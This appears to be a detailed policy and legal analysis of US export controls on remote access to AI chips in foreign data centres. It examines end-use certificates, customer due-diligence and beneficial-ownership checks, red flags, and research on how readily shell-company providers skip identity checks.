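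The cloud's liability therefore depends heavily on what it knew. The startup may have named its parent, or declined to answer and received the machines anyway. If it instead supplied a false but convincing document, the cloud has a much better defence. The reseller that supplied the chips in 2025 faces little risk under section 744.24, since nobody had thought of this rental at the time.

The cloud provider has to do due diligence even if the holding company belongs to an Indonesian conglomerate, because that is how the provider finds out that it needs no licence for the rental.

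### Services that were already running

Some data centres were already providing this much computing power to Chinese companies before the rule came out. If they want to continue, section 744.24(b)(3) requires them to obtain a licence within 90 days of the effective date, by 17 February 2027, or "face future export restrictions". Applying by then is not enough, so whether they meet the deadline depends on how fast BIS processes applications.

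A data centre that misses the deadline could lose access to new chips, which is serious for any cloud that plans to grow and for its lenders. Citing Bloomberg, Faisal (2026) reports in *US Chip Curbs Freeze Billions in Asian Data Centre Loans* that banks and funds had slowed or paused financing for projects serving ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent within days of the rule. Four loans worth a combined $7.8 billion faced delays, extra reviews or missing lenders, although no cancelled deals were reported.

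Morrison Foerster says the rule also makes "significant but contestable" assertions about the legal status of earlier deployments that gave Chinese companies remote access. The dispute matters to cloud companies because one that needed a licence in 2025 and didn't have it could face penalties whatever it does by February.

BIS has some grounds for a strict view. It presents the new control as "a logical extension of existing controls" and says a licence was already required to export advanced chips *for* entities headquartered in D:5 countries or Macau. If a Malaysian company bought 10,000 GPUs to fill a building for a single Chinese tenant, BIS could argue that the chips had been for that tenant all along. Clouds had also been warned in May 2025 that switching chips to a new use could count as a transfer.

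Cloud providers can cite the 2009 opinion, which was reaffirmed in 2014. Wiley states flatly that before November, US export controls did not bar data centres from providing remote access to users in places where exporting the chips would need a licence. The May 2025 statement covered only training for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence, which would be odd if every large commercial rental were already unlawful. BIS would also have had less need for a new section with a threshold and a transition period if existing controls already covered such rentals.

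Cloud providers seem to have the better argument on ordinary commercial rentals, where many customers share a data centre and BIS had said in writing that the service was not subject to its rules. Their case is weaker where one Chinese company chose the chips, rented the whole data centre and signed before the order went to the supplier. Such a deal may differ from a purchase in little more than the form of the contract.

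### Which duties call for an attestation

Only some of these duties require anyone to make a statement. The others require a company to find something out or notice a change, and the company can choose how to record what it did.

| Duty | Who has it | What that party must state | Who receives the statement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Obtain a licence to ship to one of the five countries | The exporter, re-exporter or transferor | Who will receive and use the chips, and for what | BIS |
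| Report a shipment under the exception for American companies | The exporter, re-exporter or transferor | That the recipient or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States | BIS |
| Obtain a licence for remote access | The seller, or whoever makes a later transfer | Who will use the computing power, and for what | BIS |
| Report use of the recommender exemption | The party relying on it | That the computing power serves only recommender systems | BIS |
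| Meet the January conditions on sales to China | The exporter, with the recipient's help | The remote users, the KYC checks and the laboratory's results | BIS |
| Carry out customer due diligence | Data centres, chip exporters and foreign foundries | No set form of words in the rule's summary | Nobody, unless BIS asks |
| Notice a later change of use | The data centre's owner or operator | Nothing until it applies for a licence | Nobody before then |

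The two reports in the table each support an exception that the company wants. An exporter has a commercial reason to believe that its buyer is American, as does a cloud to believe that its Chinese customer uses its GPUs only for ranking videos. Where a buyer is headquartered is fairly easy to check in public records, at least for a well-known company, but whether a customer runs only recommender systems is much harder to verify from outside.

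Due diligence is the duty most likely to reveal a hidden owner. The rule's summary calls for "robust due diligence" and mentions ownership and control, but it does not prescribe a certificate, a list of documents or a date for repeating the checks. It applies the duty broadly, to data centres, chip exporters and foreign foundries. By comparison, a 2024 Commerce Department proposal to make cloud companies identify their customers was aimed at American providers and their foreign resellers.

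Nothing in that summary requires the startup in Singapore to sign an end-use certificate. The GPU cloud will probably ask for one anyway, because its liability depends on what it knew, and a signed certificate is evidence of what the customer told it. The supplier of the cloud's next batch of chips may ask it for a similar certificate for the same reason.

Certificates are less useful for the licence requirement on the five countries because liability is strict. The requirement depends on where the chips are going, regardless of what the exporter knows. If a buyer falsely claims to have its headquarters in Texas, the exception does not apply, even if the exporter believed the claim. The exporter's good faith could reduce the penalty, but the export would still have needed a licence. Under section 744.24, by contrast, an honest mistake about the customer may mean there was no violation.

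### Approval in advance for a data centre

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can also review a data centre once instead of reviewing each shipment. A validated end user is a company that BIS has approved in advance to receive certain controlled goods. In October 2024, *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (BIS, 2024) extended the programme to data centres in specified destinations. American exporters could then ship to an approved data centre under one general authorization instead of applying for many individual licences, according to *export license exception expanded*, a summary for traders.

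The Bureau of Industry and Security wrote the authorization to cover everything on its control list that a data centre needs and that requires a licence, including advanced chips, except for a category of military items.

To qualify under the regulations as they stood in August 2026, an applicant needed a credible plan for, or a demonstrated record of, meeting physical, cyber and personnel security standards for large data centres, complying with US export law and respecting human rights. The company, its parents and its subsidiaries, along with their staff in their professional capacities, also had to be free of ties to military or military-intelligence end users.

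This attestation is much more demanding than a click-through certificate. The applicant makes a series of claims about itself and BIS decides whether to accept them, so an exporter can rely on the government's judgement as well as the customer's word. Many of the claims may be about the future, because BIS can accept a credible plan in place of a record. A new neocloud could in principle qualify with an unfinished building, and BIS would have to find out later whether the company had kept to the plan.

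Advance approval may have become more valuable in November, when shipments to five more countries began to need licences. A large operator with a compliance department can spread the cost of qualifying for it over thousands of chips. The GPU cloud in Johor, with 125 servers in this rental and a few suppliers, might find it simpler to apply for a licence each time it expands.

### What a landlord risks

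Under the new section, "the owner, operator of the overseas data center, or other party making the transfer" must obtain a licence after a change of use. The landlord in the Johor example can argue that it transfers nothing because it has no password to the machines. That argument is fairly strong when the cloud provider chooses all the customers, but it gets weaker if the landlord also runs the servers, introduces customers or takes a share of the rental income.

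A landlord that doesn't need a licence itself can still get into trouble because of what it learns. BIS said in its May 2025 statement that a party must not proceed with a transaction if it has knowledge that a violation has occurred or is about to occur. The general prohibition behind that statement also covers storing, financing and servicing the goods involved. If an engineer tells the landlord that the startup's owner is in Shanghai and that the cloud has no licence, continuing to house and power the servers becomes much riskier.

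The May 2025 policy statement also covers support that US persons give to training AI models when they know of a military-intelligence or weapons use. It can apply to American landlords and to American employees of foreign landlords, even if no chips change hands. For example, an American facilities manager at a Malaysian property company could be covered.

The Entity List is a risk for any foreign landlord, because BIS can list a company for acting against US national security interests without showing that it broke a rule. A listed landlord would struggle to obtain American equipment for any of its buildings. This helps explain why landlords are asking tenants about the tenants' own customers, even where the tenant has the more direct legal duty. The risk also makes it awkward for a landlord to decide how much to ask, since each answer may add to what it knows. But refusing to ask is not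 safe, because BIS warns companies not to "self-blind".

### The bill in Congress

The Remote Access Security Act would amend the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the statute that authorizes the EAR, to let BIS regulate remote access to controlled items as well as their export. The House passed the bill in January 2026 and sent it to the Senate.

The November rule achieves part of this through BIS's existing power over the export, re-export and transfer of chips, by treating a new customer or a new use as a transfer. Wiley concludes that the rule "materially narrows" the old opinion on cloud computing but does not, on its face, entirely overturn it. A cloud provider challenging the rule might argue that BIS was using its power over goods to regulate a service. That argument would be much harder to make if BIS had explicit authority over remote access.

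The bill could also matter for data centres inside the United States. A chip that goes from a factory in Arizona to a data centre in Virginia has not left the country, and the November rule's stated target is computing power in foreign data centres. A Shanghai company that rents 1,000 H100s in Virginia therefore seems to fall outside section 744.24, although the same rental in Johor would need a licence.

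## What a signed end-use certificate establishes

A GPU cloud that wants customers to describe themselves in writing usually asks for an end-use certificate, a signed statement of who will use the service, where and for what. Exoscale publishes its certificate in full. The certificate took effect on 1 December 2025, almost a year before the remote-access rule, and covers certain advanced Nvidia GPUs, including the B300.

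### Clause by clause

Four of the ten clauses deal mainly with remedies and administrative matters. The other six contain the promises and statements of fact that someone might rely on.

| Clause | What the customer promises or states | Can the signer know it? | Can Exoscale check it? | Can it become false later? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Places | No access from, to or within countries in Groups D:1, D:4 or D:5 | Mostly, for its own staff | Roughly, from IP addresses | At the next login |
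| 2. Listed parties | No access for parties on US or EU export and sanctions lists, or for companies they majority-own | Yes for names, less so for owners | For the names it has | Whenever a government changes a list |
| 3. Uses | No weapons of mass destruction, no supercomputers in restricted countries, no military use without the necessary licences | Yes, for its own work | Hardly, without looking at the work | When the customer starts a new job |
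| 4. Resale | No resale or sharing of credentials without written consent | Yes for company policy, less so for each employee | Sometimes, from odd patterns of use | At any time |
| 7. Authority | The person clicking may certify for the organization | Yes | By asking the company | Not for that click |
| 8. Headquarters and owners | No headquarters, parent or majority beneficial owner in D:1, D:4 or D:5 | The founders probably can | Partly, from company registers | On the day of a sale or a move |

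Clause 1 is stricter than US law in one respect, because it makes no exception for countries in D:1 or D:4 that BIS also lists as closer partners. D:1 and D:4 are further lists of countries, which BIS maintains for reasons of national security and missile technology, and its chip guidance leaves out the countries that appear on both kinds of list. Exoscale also has the customer promise not to use virtual private networks (VPNs) or otherwise disguise where a connection comes from, which would be the best way to hide a breach of the rest of the clause.

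Clause 2 requires the customer to screen its users, contractors and beneficial owners against the lists and to keep records that Exoscale can audit. The customer can break this promise without doing anything, because a government may list one of its contractors overnight. The rules can change too. In September 2025 BIS extended Entity List restrictions to companies owned 50% or more by listed parties, and the law firm Dorsey & Whitney (2025) urged exporters to review the certificates they had already collected from affiliates of listed companies. Those certificates might still have been true, but they were written for the earlier rule. BIS suspended the change that November, and the suspension is due to end on 9 November 2026.

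In clause 3, the customer states only what it will not do. A startup training a speech model and a front company training something quite different would accept the same words, and neither would give Exoscale a description of its work to compare with the customer's website or the size of its order. Even an honest signer knows only what its engineers are training, not who will eventually use a model it sells.

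Clause 8 is probably the most useful of the six, since the export rules depend on where a company's headquarters and ultimate parent are. The customer must also promptly report any change in the location of either. The part on individual owners is looser. It covers an owner "located in" a listed country, so an investor who moves from Shanghai to Singapore is no longer covered. Four investors in Shanghai with 15% each could argue that none of them holds 50%, although Exoscale may have included the word "aggregate" to prevent that. The duty to report changes does not mention these owners.

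When someone clicks to accept, Exoscale records the account, the person's name and email address, the time, and the version of the text. This record is good evidence that somebody using the account accepted those words on that date. It is much weaker evidence that the person knew whether they were true, because an engineer setting up a server may never have seen the shareholder register. Exoscale can also update the terms and treat continued use as agreement. This makes sense for a promise not to resell, but less for a statement about who owns the company, because it is possible that nobody has checked the register since.

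### Is remote access an export?

Exoscale's certificate also states that providing remote access to these GPUs "constitutes an export under U.S. law", and the customer acknowledges that this includes access from outside the United States or by any foreign national. Under that definition, nearly every login to a European provider would be an export.

That conflicts with BIS's long-standing opinion that renting out computing capacity is not an export. BIS (2009) added that a provider did not have to ask about a customer's nationality, and that the provider was not normally the exporter when a customer took the results abroad. However, a US person needed a licence to provide computing they knew would directly assist certain missile, chemical or biological weapons activities.

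As a general statement of US law, Exoscale's sentence was wrong when the company published it and is still wrong. The November 2026 rule does not change this, because its remote-access provision covers only large amounts of computing power for companies tied to D:5 or Macau. It does not cover a Swiss hospital that rents one B300.

This makes little difference to the contract, because a customer can promise to do more than the law requires. But the customer's acknowledgement doesn't bind BIS, and it can't turn a service into an export.

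### What counts as knowledge

According to NYU Compliance & Enforcement, a New York University law blog, the EAR has since 1996 treated a person as knowing something if they were aware that it was highly probable. BIS can infer that awareness if the person consciously disregarded facts they knew or wilfully avoided learning others. US anti-bribery law has used the same idea since 1988 against companies that pay bribes through agents.

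In 2004 BIS proposed to add a "reasonable person" standard and to replace the words "high probability". That standard could have made a cloud provider responsible for what a sensible company would have realised, even if the provider itself had not. The old wording was still in force in May 2025, when the law firm Hughes Hubbard (2025) advised chip companies to expect enforcement based on it. The test is still what the company was aware of or deliberately avoided learning.

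BIS's *Supplement No. 3 to Part 732*, its KYC guidance, explains how a company should act under this standard. Unless there are red flags or an express requirement elsewhere in the EAR, an exporter has no duty to verify or "go behind" the customer's statements, and it may repeat them in its own filings. A certificate gets most of its legal value from this permission to rely on what the customer says.

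That permission ends when a red flag appears, even if the exporter has a signed certificate on file. The exporter then has to ask about the end use, the end user or the destination, and reconsider everything it knows in light of the answer. If the red flag has an innocent explanation, the deal can go ahead. If not, the exporter should drop the deal or submit the facts to BIS, because if it proceeds, it risks being treated as having had "knowledge" of the violation.

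A company also may not deliberately avoid finding out. BIS calls this self-blinding and gives the example of a firm that instructs its sales staff to tell customers not to discuss the real end use. BIS usually treats such a policy as an aggravating factor. A GPU cloud provider with no red flags isn't necessarily self-blinding if its sign-up form doesn't ask about ultimate parent companies, but its position is much worse if it removes that question after getting awkward answers. BIS also warns that a company can be liable for what a single employee knows. If the account manager has heard that the customer's owner is in Shanghai, it doesn't help the company that its compliance department has seen only the certificate.

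The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wrote most of this guidance for exporters of goods, and the November rule may have narrowed data centres' permission to rely on a customer's word. BIS now requires data centres to do due diligence on their customers, which looks like the kind of express requirement that the KYC guidance treats as an exception to that permission. If it is, a cloud provider can no longer accept a customer's click-through certification just because it noticed nothing suspicious.

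### The red flags for data centres

BIS's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) added 11 red flags for AI chips to the general list. Several concern companies that may exist mainly on paper, such as a customer with almost no online presence, a reported end user whose address is a virtual office, or a customer that began receiving advanced chips only after the October 2022 controls. Another applies when the supplier can't determine where the customer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters.

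Two flags apply directly to data centres and clouds. One is a data centre that can't affirm it has the power, cooling and space to run the chips it has ordered. The other is a cloud that does not or cannot affirm that its users are headquartered outside China. A cloud that wants more chips therefore needs something from its customers to support its own statement. The chip supplier holds the cloud's attestation, which may rest on click-through confirmations from people the supplier doesn't know.

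BIS also recommended seven checks, mostly for new customers and cloud providers. The supplier should look at when the customer was founded, who owns it and whether the order suits the customer's business. The supplier should also tell the customer about the licence rules and seek a detailed end-user certificate. The data centre should attest in writing that the end user is authorized to operate there and that the building can run the servers. BIS calls it best practice to confirm this with a site visit or an independent auditor.

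The last check is whether a data centre can supply 10 megawatts or more to such servers, in which case it deserves extra scrutiny. An eight-GPU H100 server draws roughly 10 kilowatts at full load, so 10 megawatts can power about 8,000 H100s. The remote-access rule's threshold of about 760 H100s corresponds to roughly 1 megawatt. A data centre can therefore be far below the 2025 guidance's 10-megawatt threshold and still hold enough chips for a rental that needs a licence.

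The certificate that BIS suggests differs from Exoscale's in a way that matters. BIS wants the customer to give its line of business, the location of its own or its ultimate parent's headquarters, what it intends to do with the items, and the name of the end user if that is somebody else. New customers should supply a copy of their business licence. Each of these is a positive statement that the recipient can compare with something, and BIS tells exporters to look for mismatches, even between a telephone number and the country where the customer is supposed to be. Exoscale may collect some of this when a customer opens an account, but its certificate asks for almost none of it. (BIS had sales of chips in mind, and said that its suggestions need not replace certificates that already work.)

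### One certificate, two customers

Suppose the GPU cloud in Johor uses Exoscale's wording, and the Singapore startup accepts it on 1 December before renting its 1,000 H100s.

In the first version, the startup has sold speech software for five years and describes it on its website. When the cloud asks about the holding company in the British Virgin Islands, the founders name an Indonesian conglomerate and send a matching shareholder register. The startup pays from its own bank account in Singapore. None of this is suspicious, and the cloud has done more than collect a click-through attestation. If the register later turns out to be a good forgery and the real owner is in Shanghai, the cloud can argue convincingly that it had no knowledge, and so needed no licence under section 744.24.

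In the second version, the startup accepts the same certificate. But it declines to say who is behind the holding company, its registered address is a virtual office, and a trading company in Hong Kong pays the deposit. The first two facts match red flags in the May 2025 guidance. Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem* lists a warning sign for banks that resembles the third: a payer with no apparent connection to the end user.

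The cloud provider now has to ask the startup for an explanation. There could be an innocent one, since the startup's staff may all work from home and the Hong Kong company may handle payments for the whole conglomerate. If the startup can document this and names its parent, the rental can proceed. Pointing to clause 8, which the startup has already accepted, is not an explanation, because the provider needs to find out whether clause 8 is true.

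If the cloud provider hands over the machines despite the red flags and the customer's owner is in Shanghai, the certificate may count against the provider. Its wording shows that the provider knew headquarters and ownership mattered, and the rest of the file shows that the provider had reasons to doubt the customer's answer. If the owner is Indonesian after all, the provider has been careless but has not broken section 744.24, because red flags don't change who owns the customer. They affect what the provider should have asked and what BIS can say it knew.

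### What happens to a liar

The EAR forbids false or misleading statements and certifications, including those that reach the government "indirectly through any other person". The ban covers statements made in investigations, in connection with export control documents and required reports, or in order to carry out an export, re-export or transfer. A customer could therefore be liable if its cloud provider includes the customer's false certificate in a licence application, even if the customer never wrote to BIS.

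Most click-through certificates stay in the cloud provider's own records. The ban is harder to apply to a lie that stays there, particularly for a small rental that involves no export or transfer. Exoscale's claim that all remote access is an export would make the ban easier to apply, if it were right. The provider can still sue for breach of contract and claim under the indemnity. The lie may also reach BIS later if the provider repeats it to an investigator.

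Penalties for false statements can be modest. Export Law Blog's *Exporter CEO Fined $52k for Alleged Misrepresentations to BIS Agents* describes an executive who allegedly told federal agents that he did not know a company called Sunford was barred from receiving US exports, although Sunford had told him so. He was to pay $52,000, with half suspended if he committed no further violations for a year. Someone who lies to a foreign cloud through a shell company, from a country that won't cooperate with the United States, has less to fear than someone who lies directly to federal agents.

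### Certificates in the arms trade

Arms exporters have used similar documents for decades, and US law gives theirs more force. The regulations list a "nontransfer and use certificate" among the documents that control arms exports, as CustomsMobile shows. The foreign buyer and end user promise in it not to pass the weapons on, and the State Department can require the buyer's government to sign as well. Under the section reproduced in PocketLaw's *Misrepresentation and omission of facts*, a false statement in any such document counts as one made in a matter before a US government agency, so the general criminal law on lying to the government applies. That law usually doesn't apply when a GPU customer falsely ticks a box on a cloud provider's website.

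The State Department's Blue Lantern programme follows up only a small share of arms licences with checks abroad. Most certificates therefore depend on the signer's honesty and on whatever the exporter and the licensing officers noticed beforehand.

BIS also conducts end-use checks, which can expose false claims about a shipment. ALX Solutions, a California company whose operators US prosecutors charged with sending AI chips to China, had failed one in Singapore, according to Morrison Foerster. These checks work less well for rentals. An inspector who visits the hall in Johor will find all 125 servers in place, but would need the cloud's customer file and access logs to find out who is using them. Morrison Foerster suggests contracts that oblige customers to cooperate with end-use checks. Exoscale's customers agree to cooperate with Exoscale's own inquiries, but the certificate does not mention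 government inquiries.

### Dishonest customers sign too

The obvious objection is that a customer willing to break export law will also be willing to lie on an attestation. Defendants in a November 2025 case allegedly went to much more trouble than that, creating fake contracts to make it look as if AI chips were going to users in Malaysia and Thailand.

Defenders of certificates rightly say that a signature creates liability and a record, but these mostly help after something has gone wrong. The cloud provider can end the service without a long dispute over its right to do so, and investigators have a name, a date and a precise statement to test. Liability also deters people with something to lose. The founders of a genuine startup in Singapore have careers and assets that a court can reach, whereas a shell company's nominee director may have neither.

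Certificates do stop some ineligible customers. Suppose 100 companies apply to a cloud that accepts no company with a Chinese parent. Ninety-five are eligible, three have a Chinese parent and are honest about it, and two have one and will lie. The three honest companies leave after reading clause 8, so the cloud screens out more than half of its ineligible applicants at almost no cost. The other 97 companies sign identical certificates, and the cloud can't tell from these which two came from the companies that lied, which are the customers BIS worries about most.

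BIS notes that unwillingness to attest may itself be a red flag, so a cloud provider can learn more from a refusal than from a signature. The provider would also learn more by asking customers to name their parent company, give the address and say what they will train. Any customer can accept a statement that its parent is not in China, whether or not it is true, but one that is lying would have to invent these details, and the provider can look them up.

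## Checking who the customer is and who owns it

In a KYC check, a cloud provider compares what a customer says about itself with records that someone else keeps. The check is only as reliable as those records, and some contain little more than what the customer told someone else.

### From questionnaire to clearance

Edgevana's questionnaire covers the customer's legal details, anyone who holds 25% or more of the customer's company, the hardware and data centre the customer wants, and the end use. Someone who can legally certify the answers must sign it. On its website, Edgevana describes its own part of the process only as "We review". Egan and Heim (2023) give a better idea of what a reviewer might do in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, which draws on banking practice to list possible checks for very large customers.

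The reviewer starts with the company's documents. Egan and Heim suggest collecting proof of incorporation, the registered address, a tax number or similar identifier, the company's articles, and the names of its directors and senior managers. The reviewer then looks the company up in the official register, which takes a few minutes for the startup in the Johor example. A match shows that the company exists, but not that the applicant works there, because anyone can copy a real company's details from a public register. A careful reviewer would also contact the company at a number the applicant didn't supply.

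Registers are much less reliable on ownership. Findley, Gullo and colleagues (2022), in *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?*, point out that public registers of beneficial owners require a declaration but no proof. The British register has listed a Mr Jesus Christ, resident in "Heaven", and a Mr XXXXXX. If a reviewer finds the declared owner in such a register, the customer may only have given the register the same unproven declaration. Egan and Heim would therefore collect each owner's full name and aliases, date and place of birth, nationality, home address and government ID number.

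Those details also help with sanctions screening. Software compares the names of the company, its directors and its owners with the Entity List, the US Treasury's sanctions list and other lists, and a date of birth helps to tell a listed person from a namesake. Screening is quick and cheap, but it only finds names that a government has already listed, so a newly registered front company will pass.

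The reviewer next considers the stated use and can judge whether the hardware suits the business, for example whether a speech-recognition startup could plausibly need, and pay for, 1,000 H100s. Egan and Heim would ask only for a high-level description of the use. The signer's authority is easier to check, because a director on the register can usually sign for the company and anyone else can show written permission.

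Edgevana promises customers that they can "verify once" and "deploy with confidence." A single check is convenient for customers who return for more hardware, but their owners may have changed since. Banks face a similar problem. WilmerHale's *FinCEN Proposes Revisions to Beneficial Owner Information Collection* (2026) describes a November proposal from FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial-crime agency, to write an existing exemption into its rules. Banks would not have to collect ownership details again each time an existing business customer opened another account. The law firm sees little value in repeatedly collecting the same information, which is fair as long as the information hasn't changed. For a GPU cloud, a single sale of shares can change whether a rental needs a licence. It would be sensible to require customers to report any change of owner, and to repeat the check when they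 ask for many more GPUs.

### What an internet address and a payment card show

An internet (IP) address identifies a connection to the network. Commercial databases match addresses to countries, and often to cities, with varying accuracy. At best they locate the last machine that passed the traffic on, which may be a company gateway or a rented server far from the user. Findley, Nielson and Sharman used this in an experiment on shell companies, described in *Global Shell Games*, sending thousands of emails from the United States through proxy servers so that the messages appeared to come from Europe and East Asia.

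A login from Shanghai is therefore a good reason to ask questions, but one from Singapore provides very little information. A long record of logins can reveal more, such as whether a customer always connects through a commercial VPN. Login times wouldn't help much with the startup, because Singapore and Shanghai are in the same time zone.

The first digits of a payment card identify the bank that issued it and usually the country. A successful charge shows that the card works and that the payer has its details. The payer could be an employee, a friend or a thief, and the card carries no information about who owns the customer. In any case, few companies would pay by card for an order as large as 1,000 GPUs.

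A transfer from an account in the customer's own name is better evidence, because a bank should have checked the company before opening the account. But Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2024), in *Banking bad?*, found that banks often don't do this well. They formed shell companies, some with obvious signs of corruption, terrorist financing or tax evasion and others innocuous, and used them to send thousands of account requests to banks around the world. A company's apparent risk made little difference to whether banks offered it services or properly identified its owners. A cloud provider that relies on the customer's bank for KYC may therefore be relying on a check that was never done.

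### How much is a 24% stake?

Suppose a company headquartered in Shanghai owns 40% of the British Virgin Islands holding company that owns 60% of the startup. The Shanghai company's indirect stake in the startup is 40% × 60% = 24%.

The Shanghai company's 24% indirect stake in the startup is one percentage point below a 25% ownership threshold. If it held 42% of the holding company, it would have 25.2% of the startup and exceed the threshold. Many rules also define a beneficial owner as an individual, so the reviewer has to trace ownership through the Shanghai company to its shareholders. If two people own that company equally, each has only 12% of the startup.

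Multiplying the percentages gives the Shanghai company a 24% share of the startup's profits, but control depends on votes. The holding company can vote its whole 60% as a block and overrule the founders, who have 40%, so whoever decides how it votes controls the startup. If an Indonesian group owns the other 60% of the holding company, that group decides. If twelve investors own 5% each instead, the Shanghai company has the same 24% stake in the startup, but it is by far the holding company's largest shareholder and will probably get its way.

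A reviewer applying a control test has to know about the other shareholders, and should preferably read the shareholders' agreement, because a small investor may have the right to appoint most of the directors. The ultimate-parent test in the remote-access rule raises much the same question about the top of the ownership chain. The ultimate parent would be the Indonesian group (or its own parent) in the first case and probably the Shanghai company in the second.

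The affiliates rule is the suspended BIS rule of September 2025 on companies that Entity List parties own. Most Chinese companies are not listed, so it would not matter to them. Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Expands Entity List Controls to All Unlisted Foreign Affiliates* explains that direct and indirect stakes, singly or together, count towards the rule's 50% threshold. If the Shanghai company were listed, its 40% of the holding company would not be enough, but if two of the twelve small investors were also listed, the total would reach 50%. The holding company would then count as listed, and so apparently would the startup, because the holding company owns 60% of it. This is so even though multiplying 50% by 60% gives the listed parties a combined stake of only 30% in the startup.

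| Test | An Indonesian group owns the other 60% of the holding company | Twelve investors own 5% each |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 25% ownership | Misses the Shanghai company, at 24% | Misses the Shanghai company, at 24% |
| Control | The Indonesian group | Probably the Shanghai company |
| Ultimate parent | The Indonesian group or its own parent | Probably the Shanghai company |
| 50% affiliates rule, if in force | Does not cover the startup, even if the Shanghai company is listed | Covers the startup only if listed parties together reach 50% of the holding company |

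According to the research firm Kharon, BIS regards even a significant minority stake held by a listed party as a red flag that calls for more due diligence. Reed Smith's *BIS Adopts 50% Rule to Cover Affiliates of Listed Entities* says that exporters must determine who owns the other parties to a transaction, and need a licence if they can't work out what percentage a listed party owns.

BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) moved the end of the suspension from 9 November 2026 to 10 January 2027. If the rule then returns, suppliers that sell chips to a cloud provider will need to know what percentage of the provider each owner holds, as well as where its parent company is headquartered.

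For a large GPU rental, the ultimate-parent test decides whether the cloud needs a licence, and a form with a 25% ownership cutoff does not collect enough information to apply it. A better form would ask for a chart of every company from the customer up to its ultimate parent, with the ownership percentages and voting rights at each step.

### An experiment with shell companies

Holding companies like the one in the example are often bought from corporate service providers, firms that form companies for clients. International rules require that authorities be able to find out who really owns a company. This usually depends on whether the provider asked for identity documents. Findley and colleagues tested whether providers ask for them.

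The researchers found 3,773 providers through internet searches and sent 7,466 emails to firms in 182 countries. They posed as 21 fictitious consultants who wanted to form a company for reasons of tax, liability and confidentiality, and asked what identity documents they would need. They assigned different versions of the email at random. In the baseline version, the consultant came from a rich country with little corruption, such as Denmark or New Zealand. In others, he worked in government procurement in a country with a reputation for corruption, worked for Muslim charities in Saudi Arabia, mentioned the legal penalties for breaking the identification rule, or offered to pay extra for confidentiality.

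Of the providers that replied, 48% did not ask for proper identification and 22% asked for none at all. One American firm needed only "the name you want for your new company, that's it." The table shows the results for five versions of the email in the international sample, as a percentage of all emails sent of each version.

| Version of the email | Emails sent | Offered a company with no ID | Asked for certified ID | Did not reply |
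| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline | 1,118 | 8.7% | 18.9% | 44.9% |
| Corruption risk | 429 | 8.9% | 15.2% | 53.6% |
| Terrorism risk | 425 | 5.4% | 15.3% | 58.1% |
| Mention of penalties | 383 | 7.6% | 15.9% | 49.6% |
| Offer to pay extra | 381 | 6.0% | 14.2% | 49.9% |

Providers were a little warier of the customer with apparent links to terrorism, but the corruption risk made hardly any difference to how many offered an anonymous company. Mentioning penalties did not make them more careful. When the customer offered to pay extra, fewer providers asked for certified documents, but fewer also offered a company without asking for any documents.

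Providers in tax havens screened customers more strictly than those in rich countries. A customer would have had to approach more than 25 providers in tax havens to be offered an untraceable company, compared with about 10 in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Among American providers that replied, 41.5% required no documents.

The researchers repeated the experiment in 2020 and 2021. This time, 10% of approaches led to an offer with no ID, compared with 8.7% in the first round, and full compliance fell from 9.7% to 5.6%. Findley and colleagues caution that the two groups of providers were different, so it is safer to say that compliance did not improve than that it got worse.

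A genuine certificate of incorporation is weak evidence that anybody has identified the company's owner. A certificate from the British Virgin Islands isn't necessarily weaker evidence than one from Delaware. A cloud provider that asks for a passport, a shareholder register and the chain of ownership may be the first business to do so.

The experiment measured replies to emails from people who were openly interested in secrecy. It did not measure completed sales or test GPU clouds. Clouds may be more careful, particularly with orders large enough to involve a sales team, and they could lose access to chips if they accept the wrong customer. But like company sellers, they earn money from the customers they check. A similar test of GPU clouds, using fictitious startups and holding companies, would be worth running.

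In several countries that regulate corporate service providers, the providers almost always asked for identity documents. Careful checking is therefore possible when providers are supervised.

### What a pass is worth

Even a good check can miss some front companies. In a made-up example, 10 of the 1,000 companies that apply to a cloud provider are fronts for owners it may not serve. The check catches 8 of them, but it also flags 5% of the honest companies, perhaps because their paperwork is untidy or an owner shares a name with someone on a sanctions list.

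| | Applicants | Flagged | Cleared |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fronts | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| Honest companies | 990 | about 50 | about 940 |
| Total | 1,000 | about 58 | about 942 |

Before the check, 1 applicant in 100 was a front. Among those who pass, about 1 in 470 is, so a pass is real evidence in the customer's favour. A flag is far from proof that a company is a front, because only 8 of the 58 flagged companies, or about one in seven, are. A cloud provider that rejected all 58 would turn away about 50 honest customers, so it needs people to investigate the flagged companies.

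The 80% assumption is also generous, because fronts can study a published form and prepare for it. If the check catches only 2 of the 10, the other 8 are among about 948 cleared companies, or 1 in 119, and a pass is almost no evidence that a customer is genuine. The fronts that get through are likely to be the best prepared, and they may want the largest clusters. Counting customers therefore understates the problem, because two fronts with 1,000 GPUs each matter more than a hundred small startups.

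A front company rejected by one cloud provider can apply to another. If each provider independently catches 80% of fronts, a front that applies to three has a 49% chance of getting into at least one (1 − 0.8³). The real figure could be lower, since a bad forgery may fail everywhere. Providers would catch more fronts if they could warn each other.

### The 2024 proposal for American clouds

In January 2024 the US Department of Commerce (2024) proposed making identity checks compulsory for American IaaS providers. An executive order from the last days of the first Trump administration had required it to propose rules for verifying the identity of foreign customers. The main concern was foreign hackers who rent American servers, though a later order added the training of large AI models.

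The *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024), reproduced by AGORA, would have required each provider to have a written customer identification programme. Before opening an account for a foreign customer, the provider would have had to collect the customer's name, address, the locations where it would use the service, the country whose laws it was formed under, its beneficial owners (by the usual test of a 25% stake or substantial control), its means and source of payment, an email address and a telephone number. The provider would also have had to record the IP address and time of each login.

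The provider would then have to verify these details well enough to form a "reasonable belief" that it knew who the customer was. Its programme would have to include rules for when to refuse an account, restrict it during the checks or close it. Customers would have to report new beneficial owners, and the provider would have to check periodically that its information was still accurate. It would also have to keep the records for at least two years after the account was closed or last used.

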